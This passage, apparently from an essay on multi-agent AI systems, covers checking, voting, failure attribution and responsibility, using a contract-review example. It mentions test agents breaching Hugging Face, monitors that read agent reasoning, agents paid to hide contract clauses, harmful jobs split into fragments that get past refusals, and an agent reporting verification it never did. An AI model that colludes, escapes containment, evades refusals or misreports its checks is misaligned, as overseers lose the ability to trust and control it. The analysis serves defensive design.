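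Isolation has to cover everything the agents share, including software stores, files and websites. OpenAI now uses more isolated environments and has AI monitors read the agents' reasoning in tests of its strongest models. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A requester can't impose any of this on outside agents that run on their operators' own computers. It could insist that they run in a neutral host's environment, but operators may refuse to hand over their instructions and tools. Isolation also can't stop an operator from giving all its accounts the same instructions beforehand.

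Comparing answers with outside facts works no matter how many agents coordinate, provided they can't reach the records or the person doing the checking. A short audit will expose a panel that answers by page count, but a group with a narrower aim is harder to catch. Suppose a supplier pays operators to hide the renewal clauses in 20 of its contracts, while the agents handle the rest honestly. A random audit of 300 contracts has only a 46% chance of including any of the 20. If last year's payments on each of the 20 were ten times those on an ordinary contract, and the requester makes the chance of an audit proportional to those payments, the chance of including at least one rises above 99%. The payment figures should come from the firm's own accounts, because agents who supplied them could report smaller sums to lower the odds of an audit.

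## Splitting a job into pieces that can be checked

An audit works best on short, definite answers. A lawyer can quickly check whether one contract renews, but checking the firm's total exposure would mean redoing much of the job. How much of a job anyone can check therefore depends on how the requester divides it. Crowdsourcing researchers faced this problem when they moved from labelling photographs to tasks such as editing. Two careful editors rarely hand in the same text, so the researchers couldn't simply accept the answer most workers gave.

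### Find, fix and verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. Roughly 30% of the work returned on open-ended tasks like these was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, including one who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors and inserted a single character. Others did too much, including one who replaced a single adjective with ten.

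Their solution, Find-Fix-Verify, splits the editing into three stages. To shorten a paragraph, the software does the following:

1. **Find.** Ten workers each mark passages that could be shorter. The software keeps every passage that at least two of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Five workers see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked passage. Each suggests a shorter version and votes on whether to cut the passage altogether.
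3. **Verify.** Five new workers flag versions that have bad grammar or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes them. Nobody who wrote a version may judge it.

If workers could choose what to fix, the lazy ones would all fix the easiest error. Separating the first two stages sends them to passages they would have ignored. It also groups the edits by passage, so the software can compare different attempts at the same one.

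The threshold of two in ten is low because different people notice different problems. If each worker has a 30% chance of noticing a given problem, at least two of the ten will mark it 85% of the time, while a majority will mark it only 5% of the time.

One pass shortened five test texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Of 126 suggested edits, 37 were ungrammatical. Verifiers in the Verify step caught 19 of these but also rejected 15 good edits, so the share of ungrammatical edits fell only from 29% to 20%.

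Proofreading went better. The workers found 33 of the 49 errors in the test texts and corrected 29, while Word's own checker found 15. Nearly half of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but the verifiers usually picked a good one. Here they chose the best of several versions, which is probably easier than judging each version separately.

Of the 20 remaining errors, 16 never got past the Find stage. The same could happen in the contract review. If no agent marks the amendment that cancels a renewal clause, the orchestrator won't ask anyone to interpret it, no matter how many agents verify the answer.

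Separate edits can also clash. In one technical paragraph, two workers shortened different parts of the same sentence. One cut a phrase in brackets, and the other kept the bracketed phrase and cut the main one, so the two halves no longer matched. The next section covers failures like this, where each edit is acceptable by itself.

### Working in parallel or in turn

The Fix stage collects versions in parallel from workers who don't see each other's attempts. Workers can also take turns, each improving the previous version. Little and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2010 on writing, brainstorming and transcribing blurry text. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports that taking turns gives better results on average and less variation, but the best individual results come from working in parallel.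 In transcription, a bad early guess could mislead later workers.

Suppose five agents each draft a summary of a contract's payment terms. Their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of the five drafts will average about 72. If each agent improves the previous agent's draft instead, the final version might average 68. Parallel drafting produces the better summary, but only if somebody can tell which draft is best, because a draft picked at random averages 60.

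### When the plan has to change

All of these methods depend on somebody being able to write down the steps before the work starts. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues tried this on design and engineering in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, with paid experts who passed work along a planned sequence of tasks. Three of the same researchers later followed 22 workers in six crowd teams on web development projects, in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018). The workflows helped the workers coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when the work required it. The researchers argue that complex work always needs such changes, so fixed workflows may never be able to handle it. Six teams can't show how common the problem is, but the finding is more credible because the researchers had reason to want workflows to succeed.

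A contract review can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a contract contains a renewal clause, and it finds a letter in which the supplier gave up the right to renew. The correct answer is still "yes", but the firm's total will be wrong. The orchestrator could allow a third answer, "the question doesn't fit", and send those contracts to a person. Some crowdsourcing systems had a "panic button" for this purpose.

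Letting workers redesign the job is riskier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that when workers wrote tasks for each other, poor instructions caused errors that spread from task to task, and sometimes endless loops.

### Crowd workflows rebuilt with language models

After reviewing 107 papers, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rebuild three workflows designed for crowd workers. The overall plans carried over, but the model needed smaller tasks than people did. In one workflow, Soylent, workers could edit, merge or delete phrases in a single task, while the model did better with a separate request for each operation. Another, Cascade, sorts items into categories and had given people eight items at a time. The model tried to categorise several items together, so the researchers gave it one at a time.

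The model also made mistakes that people rarely make. It marked phrases for shortening that weren't in the text, and it altered quotations. The researchers added ordinary code that rejected such edits. In Mechanical Novel, a workflow for writing stories, the model kept making the same suggestions. Listing the earlier suggestions and telling it to avoid them seemed to make the repetition worse. A separate request that checked each new suggestion for repetition worked better.

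The table compares the rebuilt workflows with a single request to the same model.

| Workflow | Average calls to the model | Time, workflow and single request | Quality compared with a single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting items (Cascade) | 18,898 | 44 minutes, 24 seconds | Never left out an item, whereas 84% of the single-request results did |
| Shortening text (Soylent) | 127 | 105 seconds, 9 seconds | Closer to the requested length for light cuts, but with some abrupt transitions |
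| Writing stories (Mechanical Novel) | 2,398 | 24 minutes, 22 seconds | Raters preferred its originality by 137 votes to 63, but its plots by only 93 to 107 |

Splitting the work made it easier to control properties that a program can measure, such as length and completeness, but it didn't reduce the number of items in the wrong category. The vote on plots was close enough to be due to chance, but the researchers also found repeated information and disjointed scenes in the stories, because the model had edited one scene at a time.

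A single request asking the model to go through all three Soylent stages produced results more like the full workflow's than a simple request's, though they were less accurate on length. Some of the benefit therefore came from spelling out the steps, which requires only one agent.

Current models can read far longer texts than GPT-3.5, so the researchers would no longer need to cut articles into blocks of ten sentences. The checks in ordinary code are still just as useful. In the contract review, a program can confirm almost instantly that all 500 contracts in a batch have an answer and that every fee is a number.

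### Why long chains fail

Smaller pieces mean more steps, and in a chain each step builds on the one before. Suppose every step is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and nobody corrects them. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100}=0.366,$$

or about 37%. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 100 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, each step has to be right 99.99% of the time.

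The 10,000 contracts don't form a chain like this, because a wrong answer about one contract doesn't affect the reading of the next. But the work on a single contract can be a chain, since an agent may have to find the original agreement, apply three amendments in order, find the current fee and adjust it for inflation. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all six succeed 94% of the time, which would leave about 590 wrong sums if every contract were like this.

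### Voting on every step

A requester can stop mistakes from building up by having several agents do each step and settling on an answer before the next step begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this by asking for new answers to the same step until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

Let $p$ be the chance that a vote is right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes. It must have received $w+k$ votes, so any particular sequence of these votes has probability

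$$p^{\,w+k}(1-p)^{w}.$$

Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability

$$p^{\,w}(1-p)^{w+k}.$$

The first probability is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times the second, whatever the value of $w$. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, so the overall odds of choosing the right answer are also $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ to 1. If the job has $s$ steps, the chance that all of them come out right is

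$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

The table shows the results for a million steps when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead ($k$) | Odds that a step is right | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 36% | 3.06 |
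| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 99% | 4.08 |

When each vote is 99% likely to be right, each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 99. A job with 99 times as many steps therefore needs a lead of only one more vote to be equally reliable. Less accurate agents need more votes. At 90% accuracy per vote, a 99% chance of completing a million steps correctly takes a lead of nine and about 11 votes per step. At 60%, it takes a lead of 46 and about 230 votes per step.

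The size of the pieces also matters, because votes count together only if their answers match exactly. If each agent does 100 steps at a time, a mistake in any of them spoils its vote. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with 99% accuracy per step, pieces of 100 steps cost about 2.7 times as much overall as single steps, and pieces of 500 steps cost about 150 times as much.

Researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone almost always failed with more than five or six disks. MAKER used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a required lead of three votes, and made every move correctly.

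This was a favourable task for voting. Every agent received a rule for choosing the next move, along with the previous move and the current position of the disks, so no agent had to plan. A few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether agents can carry out instructions reliably. In a smaller experiment, agents multiplied large numbers and also decided how to split the job. They solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

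Exact matching was also easy because a correct move has only one form. The same is true of yes-or-no answers and annual fees, but not of summaries of payment terms. The orchestrator would need another agent to judge whether two summaries mean the same thing, and that agent could be wrong.

The agents also rarely made the same mistake on the same step. In two trial runs on 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because the model made about one mistake per thousand steps, and two runs with independent mistakes would almost never overlap. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, especially when the researchers counted very long or badly formatted answers. MAKER discarded such answers and asked again, which removed some of the overlap.

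One step took 18 votes. The published examples include two wrong answers that misread the same disk as the top one and chose the same illegal move. But they described the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If the descriptions had matched, both votes would have counted toward the same wrong answer.

As with majority voting, extra votes make things worse if most agents make the same mistake. If 60% of votes go to one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three, and 16% with a lead of four. In a chain of a million steps, a single step like this would probably ruin the result.

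### When a team beats a single agent

MAKER's task came with its steps already separated. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic jobs, where an orchestrator may have to decide what to split. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same tools, and the researchers tried to give them equal computing budgets.

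In an independent team, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results. The other two kinds were decentralised teams, which debated until they reached a consensus, and hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The table shows the average share of tasks completed with independent and centralised teams.

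| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The centralised team achieved the best result, a relative gain of 80.8% in financial analysis. Its agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined what they found. The worst result was the independent team's relative loss of 70% in planning. The planning tasks involved crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last.

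The records of these tasks show why teams did badly. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. Across the study, single agents took about 7 turns per task and centralised teams about 28. Because the budget was fixed, the messages that teams sent left less of it for the work.

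Teams also tended to help less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a success rate of about 45%, above which adding agents usually didn't help. This pattern is the best-supported result in the study, but the exact figure is uncertain because they calculated it from two estimated effects, one of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their averages also include exceptions. The centralised team did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though single agents completed only 34% of them. In office tasks, where a single agent already completed 63%, decentralised teams did slightly better.

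The study gives independent teams a "trace-level" error factor of 17.2 and centralised teams one of 4.4, compared with 1 for a single agent. The researchers estimated these factors from the text in the agents' traces to measure how much extra work came from coordination failures, such as agents acting on each other's mistakes. The factors don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong results. Single agents failed on about 53% of tasks on average, so no team could fail even twice as often.

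The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The paper puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but its average success rates imply a range of 0.98 to 1.18. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which gives

$$\frac{0.630}{0.534}=1.18.$$

Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time on average, 1.01 times the single-agent rate, though they took more turns. This ratio varied widely between tasks. It was 0.57 for the centralised team in financial analysis and 1.92 for the independent team in planning.

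The agents in the independent team never voted, so the team's poor results aren't evidence against voting. The results do suggest that hiring several agents and pasting their work together is usually a bad idea.

### When one agent can do the whole job

The newest models in the main part of the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents in late 2026 can do much longer tasks alone. If an agent's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.99% per step, the longest chain it can complete at least half the time grows from 68 steps to about 6,900. A requester can therefore split a job into larger pieces as agents improve. The study's results also suggest that adding agents will help less on a given task as single agents get better at it.

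To check the work, the requester needs separate results for each contract, but not always more agents. A single agent could review all 10,000 contracts and return a table with the renewal answer, the supporting clause and the annual fee for each one. The lawyer could audit this table as easily as one produced by fifty agents. If the agent returned only the total, the lawyer would have almost nothing to audit.

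Speed is still a good reason to divide the job, because a hundred agents can read separate contracts at once with little need to communicate. Dividing it can also save money if cheap models can handle the simple pieces. Using GPT-4.1 mini saved Meyerson and colleagues thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Division can also help keep information confidential, since an outside agent that looks for renewal clauses doesn't need to see the prices. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow tasks also make agents easier to audit and give them less opportunity to collude, but they didn't test this.

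The strongest reason for splitting a job is probably that someone other than the original worker can check the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether models can check their own answers. Self-checking helped in some studies, but in others models tended to agree with their earlier answers even when these were wrong. Soylent's rule that nobody may judge their own edit is easy to apply to agents, preferably with a checker that runs on a different model or uses different evidence.

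For the contract review, this suggests dividing the work between contracts but not within them. One agent would read each contract with all its amendments and record the answer, the clause and the fee. Another would check a share of the results against payment records, and an ordinary program would add up the fees. The orchestrator should keep related contracts together where it can, because a framework agreement with a supplier may change the renewal terms of twenty other contracts, and an agent that receives only one of the twenty cannot find this out.

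## Errors that appear only when the pieces are joined

Even if every agent reads its contracts correctly, combining their answers can produce an error. Suppose all 10,000 contracts renew, each costs $10,000 a year, and each runs for three years. The firm will owe $100 million next year and $300 million over the full term. One agent reads half of the contracts, is told to report the annual fee, and returns $10,000 for each. A second agent reads the other half, is told to report "the value of the contract", and returns $30,000 for each. A program adds the figures and gets $200 million, which matches neither total.

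This work would pass most of the checks in the earlier sections. A lawyer who compared a sample of answers with the instructions would find no mistakes, and five agents given the same instructions would agree. The mistake is in how the two sets of instructions fit together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents in other systems can also arise from interactions among parts that all work as designed, so checking each part can't replace checking the whole.

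*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent looking for accommodation treated prices per night as totals for a two-night stay. Later agents used those figures to plan the itinerary. A check then corrected an unrelated arithmetic mistake in the budget for food and activities, but left the accommodation at half its true cost.

### How the joins fail

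The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). It sorts failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Problems with the system's design, including its instructions, account for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and problems with verification for 23.5%. The table matches four ways the contract review could go wrong with the closest MAST types.

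| Failure | Example in the contract review | Closest MAST types and their share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear specification | The instructions ask for "the fee" without mentioning tax | Not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Lost context | The agent never receives the amendment that halves the fee | Lost conversation history (2.8%), withheld information (0.9%), ignored input from another agent (1.9%) |
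| Mismatched definitions | One agent reports yearly sums and another full-term sums | No close match |
| Assumed checking | The agent that adds up the sums assumes somebody else checked the units | Missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

These types account for only about 30% of the failures. The most common type, at 15.7%, was repeating steps, which an agent can do on its own. MAST is therefore good evidence that the failures in the table happen, but not that most failures occur where the pieces are joined. A language model labelled the records, and the labels don't establish causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that verification failures were also frequent in runs that succeeded.

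Some of the checking agents in the MAST records tested the wrong thing. In one system that wrote a chess program, the checking agent made sure that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in a setting closer to a market, where agents acted for different people or companies and kept their files private. The agents ran on recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent accepted website text that another had quoted, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

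Lost context was common too. An agent working on an antitrust case said that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent in its directory had the report and could be reached. Agents usually contacted each other only if the task named the documents they lacked. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, and they make claims about which failures occur rather than how often.

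Mismatched definitions are probably the easiest of these failures to prevent. The orchestrator can require every agent to return an amount, a currency and a period in separate fields, and an ordinary program can convert $30,000 over three years into $10,000 a year. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed-rule checks of this sort whenever one agent hands work to another, including checks for missing or altered details. These checks won't catch an agent that labels a three-year total as a one-year amount.

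### Fragments that hide a purpose

If the second agent had known that its figures were for next year's budget, it might have questioned its instructions. A worker that sees only part of a job often can't tell what would make the whole job go wrong, or whether it should be helping with it.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain raised the second problem for crowd work in a 2009 lecture, *Minds for Sale*. He imagined a government paying online workers to match photographs of protesters with identity photographs. Each worker would see two faces and say whether they belonged to the same person. Someone who would refuse to help arrest a protester might do so unknowingly for a few cents.

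Language models have the same difficulty, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can judge only the request it receives. One agent could list the people who signed a firm's contracts, another could find their home addresses, and a third could pick out those who had complained about the firm. Each task might look like office work, but the combined result could be a list of people to intimidate. If the agents run on models from different developers, perhaps only the orchestrator can notice the harm.

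Narrow tasks help protect confidentiality, as discussed in the previous section, but they also make misuse easier to hide. Telling every agent the purpose of the job would help honest requesters avoid mistakes, with some loss of privacy. It would do much less against a dishonest requester, who can invent a purpose.

### Which error was decisive?

Once somebody notices that the total is wrong, the firm will want to know where the mistake came from. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that made a job fail. The usual target is the decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the job failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

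$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

In other words, correcting that step would have saved the job. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

The definition works poorly when two mistakes are each enough to ruin the job. Suppose the finance director rejects any total that is more than $1 million out. An early mistake adds $5 million, and a later, unrelated one adds $8 million. If only one of them is corrected, the director will still reject the total.

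The result then depends on what happens after the correction. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the rest of the run continue from there. If the second mistake would still happen, neither mistake is decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' original version also corrects the later actions. Taken literally, this makes the $5 million mistake decisive but not the $8 million one, even though the $8 million mistake alone would have made the total wrong.

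*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) handles such cases by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. Measured in dollars, that means correcting the later mistake, which added $8 million, rather than the first, which added $5 million. But if the later mistake had subtracted $8 million, the total would be $3 million too low. Correcting only the first mistake would then leave the total $8 million too low, and correcting only the second would leave it $5 million too high, so either correction alone would make the error larger.

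Another option is to assign blame to more than one mistake. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each correction over every order in which the corrections could be made. In the example with two overstatements, the first correction has no effect and the second saves the job, in either order, so each mistake gets half the blame. *ASCon* (2026) treats the correct answer as a set of faulty agents and steps. A firm that wants to repair its system needs the full list, because otherwise both mistakes will happen again.

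Recoverable errors cause a different problem, because methods disagree about which agent is responsible. Suppose an extraction agent reports a full-term sum and a checking agent approves it, even though the checker's only job is to make sure that every sum is annual. Fixing either step would have made the total correct. The earliest-error rule picks the extraction agent, and so does LongRCA, which excludes later steps that only pass an error on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, pick the checker, because the job was recoverable until the checker failed to do its part.

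If operators' pay depended on who was penalised for an error, penalising only the extraction agents would let checkers approve everything at no risk, and penalising only the checkers would let extraction agents leave their mistakes for the checkers to catch. Penalising both would avoid these problems. The next section considers whether both are also morally to blame.

LongRCA also treats an instruction as the decisive step if it already contains the error and an agent faithfully carries it out. In the $200 million example, this rule attributes the error to the orchestrator. That seems right, but the orchestrator would probably also be the one investigating the error.

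### How often the search succeeds

People take a long time to find the decisive error in a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best results from language models in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the exact step.

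The Who&When records mostly contain each agent's output, without the full instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that these missing inputs make at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with complete records, and tested the same method with different parts of the record removed.

| Information available (TraceElephant) | Correct agent | Correct step |
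|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, without the correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Access to the inputs mattered far more than the ability to rerun steps. The fourth row is closest to the contract review because the firm doesn't know the correct total.

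Results on Who&When have improved a lot since 2025. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and follows handovers and repeated figures back through the record, so the model reads mainly the steps that fed into the result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the agent at fault in 69.6% of the runs and the faulty step in 46.2%. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much older model, without giving it the correct answers, and found the faulty step in 50.0% of the shorter runs and 32.8% of the longer ones.

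Simple prompts with newer models do about as well. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra located the step in 52% of the shorter runs and 36% of the longer ones. But accuracy can depend heavily on how a model receives the record. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each of the longer records in one piece, it found only 3% of the steps.

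Locating the decisive error is still difficult in long runs. LongRCA contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and half of the decisive errors are at least 48 steps from the end. The best method in the original study found the right step in 24.1% of runs, and CoLFA found it in 23.6% with a different model. The original study's method also named the right agent in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the role most often responsible in each type of task would have scored 40.3%.

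Some of these misses may be cases with no clear answer. When two people labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a contractor who lost money over one of those labels would have reason to contest it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that investigators can't tell from a finished record whether something caused an error or merely happened in the same run. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only the suspected error and let the run continue. Restoring the system exactly is difficult. When they restored 24 saved states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low failure rate and 20 at a higher one. The saved files had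 left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched.

No language model took part in that test, and the differences never changed the final result. An exact repeat may be impossible when a developer hosts the model. An investigator can instead run both versions many times and compare how often each fails, if the old model is still available.

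### When subcontractors keep their traces

The TraceElephant results come from developers' own systems, where every record is available. In a market, the orchestrator has its own instructions and the answers it received, but an outside agent's trace stays with that agent's operator.

The orchestrator's records are enough to explain the error in the $200 million example, because they show the mismatch between the two sets of instructions. They are little help with the scanned Portuguese contract from the first section, which passed through extraction, translation and text-recognition agents. If a fee of $1,000 comes back as $7,000, any of the three could have misread the first digit. The requester can refuse to pay the extraction operator, who can try to recover the money from the next operator in the chain. But this doesn't show which agent to replace, and each operator has a reason to blame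 the next.

Operators also have little reason to volunteer a trace. It can expose other clients' information, and the requester can use it as evidence against the operator. An operator that withholds its trace may look no worse than an honest competitor whose trace contains a mistake.

A requester that negotiates for access in advance may not need the full trace. For each sum, the three operators could return the image of the relevant line, the recognised text, the translation and the extracted figure. A lawyer could see in a minute or two where the 1 became a 7, without learning anything about how the agents work. This would show which agent made the mistake but not always why, which mainly matters to the operator.

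### Testing the whole result

Catching a bad total before anybody relies on it usually takes less work than tracing the error afterwards. If the firm paid $98 million under these contracts last year, it should question a forecast of $200 million. Errors in a sum are also easy to attribute, because the firm can compare each agent's half with last year's payments and see that one is about three times too high.

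A comparison with last year catches only large errors. If the second agent had reported full-term sums for just 200 contracts, the total would be $4 million too high, and the resulting forecast of $104 million would look like an ordinary price rise.

Sending the same 20 contracts to both agents would be a more sensitive test for this kind of mistake. One would return $10,000 for each and the other $30,000, although each followed its instructions. A vote among agents with the same instructions would hide the mismatch. The firm could also have a lawyer work out the total for 50 contracts drawn from both halves, then compare it with the entire system's total for the same 50. This would take the lawyer about eight hours and would also catch mistakes that both agents share.

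Many multi-agent systems check only whether each agent has finished its part. There is some evidence that also checking the work against the overall goal helps. When Cemri and colleagues added such a check to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

Checking only the outcome can miss bad conduct along the way. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, a client's agent and a supplier's agent negotiated $24,000 in compensation for a service failure. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

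### Duties to keep records

Tests of the whole result will miss some errors, so the requester needs records that last until those errors are found. Collecting these records is not technically difficult. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their models. The program copied every request and response without any change to the agents. A requester could ask operators to do the same and keep the copies, along with the model version, the documents used and the names of any subcontractors.

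Keeping the copies out of the agent's reach doesn't stop its operator from editing them later. To deter this, the requester could demand a sealed fingerprint of each record on delivery. The fingerprint would reveal any later change, but wouldn't prove that the record was accurate when the operator sealed it. A neutral host that runs the copying program would give stronger evidence, but would require trusting another company with confidential contracts.

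Legal duties cover only part of this. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs in systems it classes as high-risk, and requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An ordinary review of supplier contracts is unlikely to fall into that class. The six-month minimum would also be too short, because a mistake about next year's renewals may not surface until an unexpected invoice arrives more than a year later. The requester would do better to set a retention period in its contract with each operator, lasting at least until the final invoice for the forecast year, and to require the same of every subcontractor.

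## Who is responsible when no single worker caused the failure

With good records, the firm can find out how the contract review arrived at $200 million instead of $100 million, but it still has to decide who should be held responsible for the mistake. Suppose the finance director believes the forecast and moves an extra $100 million from investments that earn 4% a year into an account that pays nothing. Nine days later, somebody compares the total with last year's payments. By then the firm has lost about $100,000 in interest.

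Everyone involved has a defence. The second agent's operator was told to report "the value of the contract" and did so. The company that supplied the adding program can show the sum is correct. The company behind the orchestrator points out that every answer matched its instructions.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues recount in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that she found the problem at four levels: companies where nobody makes all the decisions, teams that write separate parts of a program, programs that depend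 on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault instead of the code. They add that many companies now build on models that somebody else trained, and that many people contributed to each of those models.

As an argument, the problem looks like this:

1. A party deserves blame for a harm only if its conduct helped cause the harm and it was at fault.
2. When many parties contribute to a harm, sometimes none of them meets both conditions.
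3. Only a party that deserves blame has to answer for a harm.
4. Therefore, nobody has to answer for some of the harms that many parties cause together.

Thompson (2017) thinks people accept the second premise too easily. *Designing Responsibility* gives two tests of responsibility. Under the first, a person's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the second, ignorance or compulsion can excuse the person, but ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known that such mistakes were likely.

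The second premise is false in the contract review. The first agent's operator passes easily, because the firm needed annual fees and got them. The second operator's figures helped cause the error, and it could have asked what "value" meant, but it had no way to know that another agent was reporting annual fees. The orchestrator fails both tests. It sent out both instructions, and any company that splits up a financial job should expect mix-ups over units and periods. This holds even if a language model worded the instructions, because the company chose to let it do so without requiring a period beside every sum. The finance director moved $100 million without making a simple comparison and probably deserves some blame too.

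The causal test needs an amendment when two mistakes are each enough to ruin the job, like the overstatements of $5 million and $8 million in the previous section. Each operator can say that the director would have rejected the total anyway, and accepting that excuse from both would leave nobody responsible. Thompson therefore also counts conduct as a cause if it would have been necessary for the failure without the other sufficient cause, so both mistakes qualify.

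Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If one operator carelessly reports a full-term sum and another carelessly approves it, both deserve blame, and neither's carelessness excuses the other's. The $100,000 loss, however, is a fixed amount, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others have to pay.

### Answering for a harm without deserving blame

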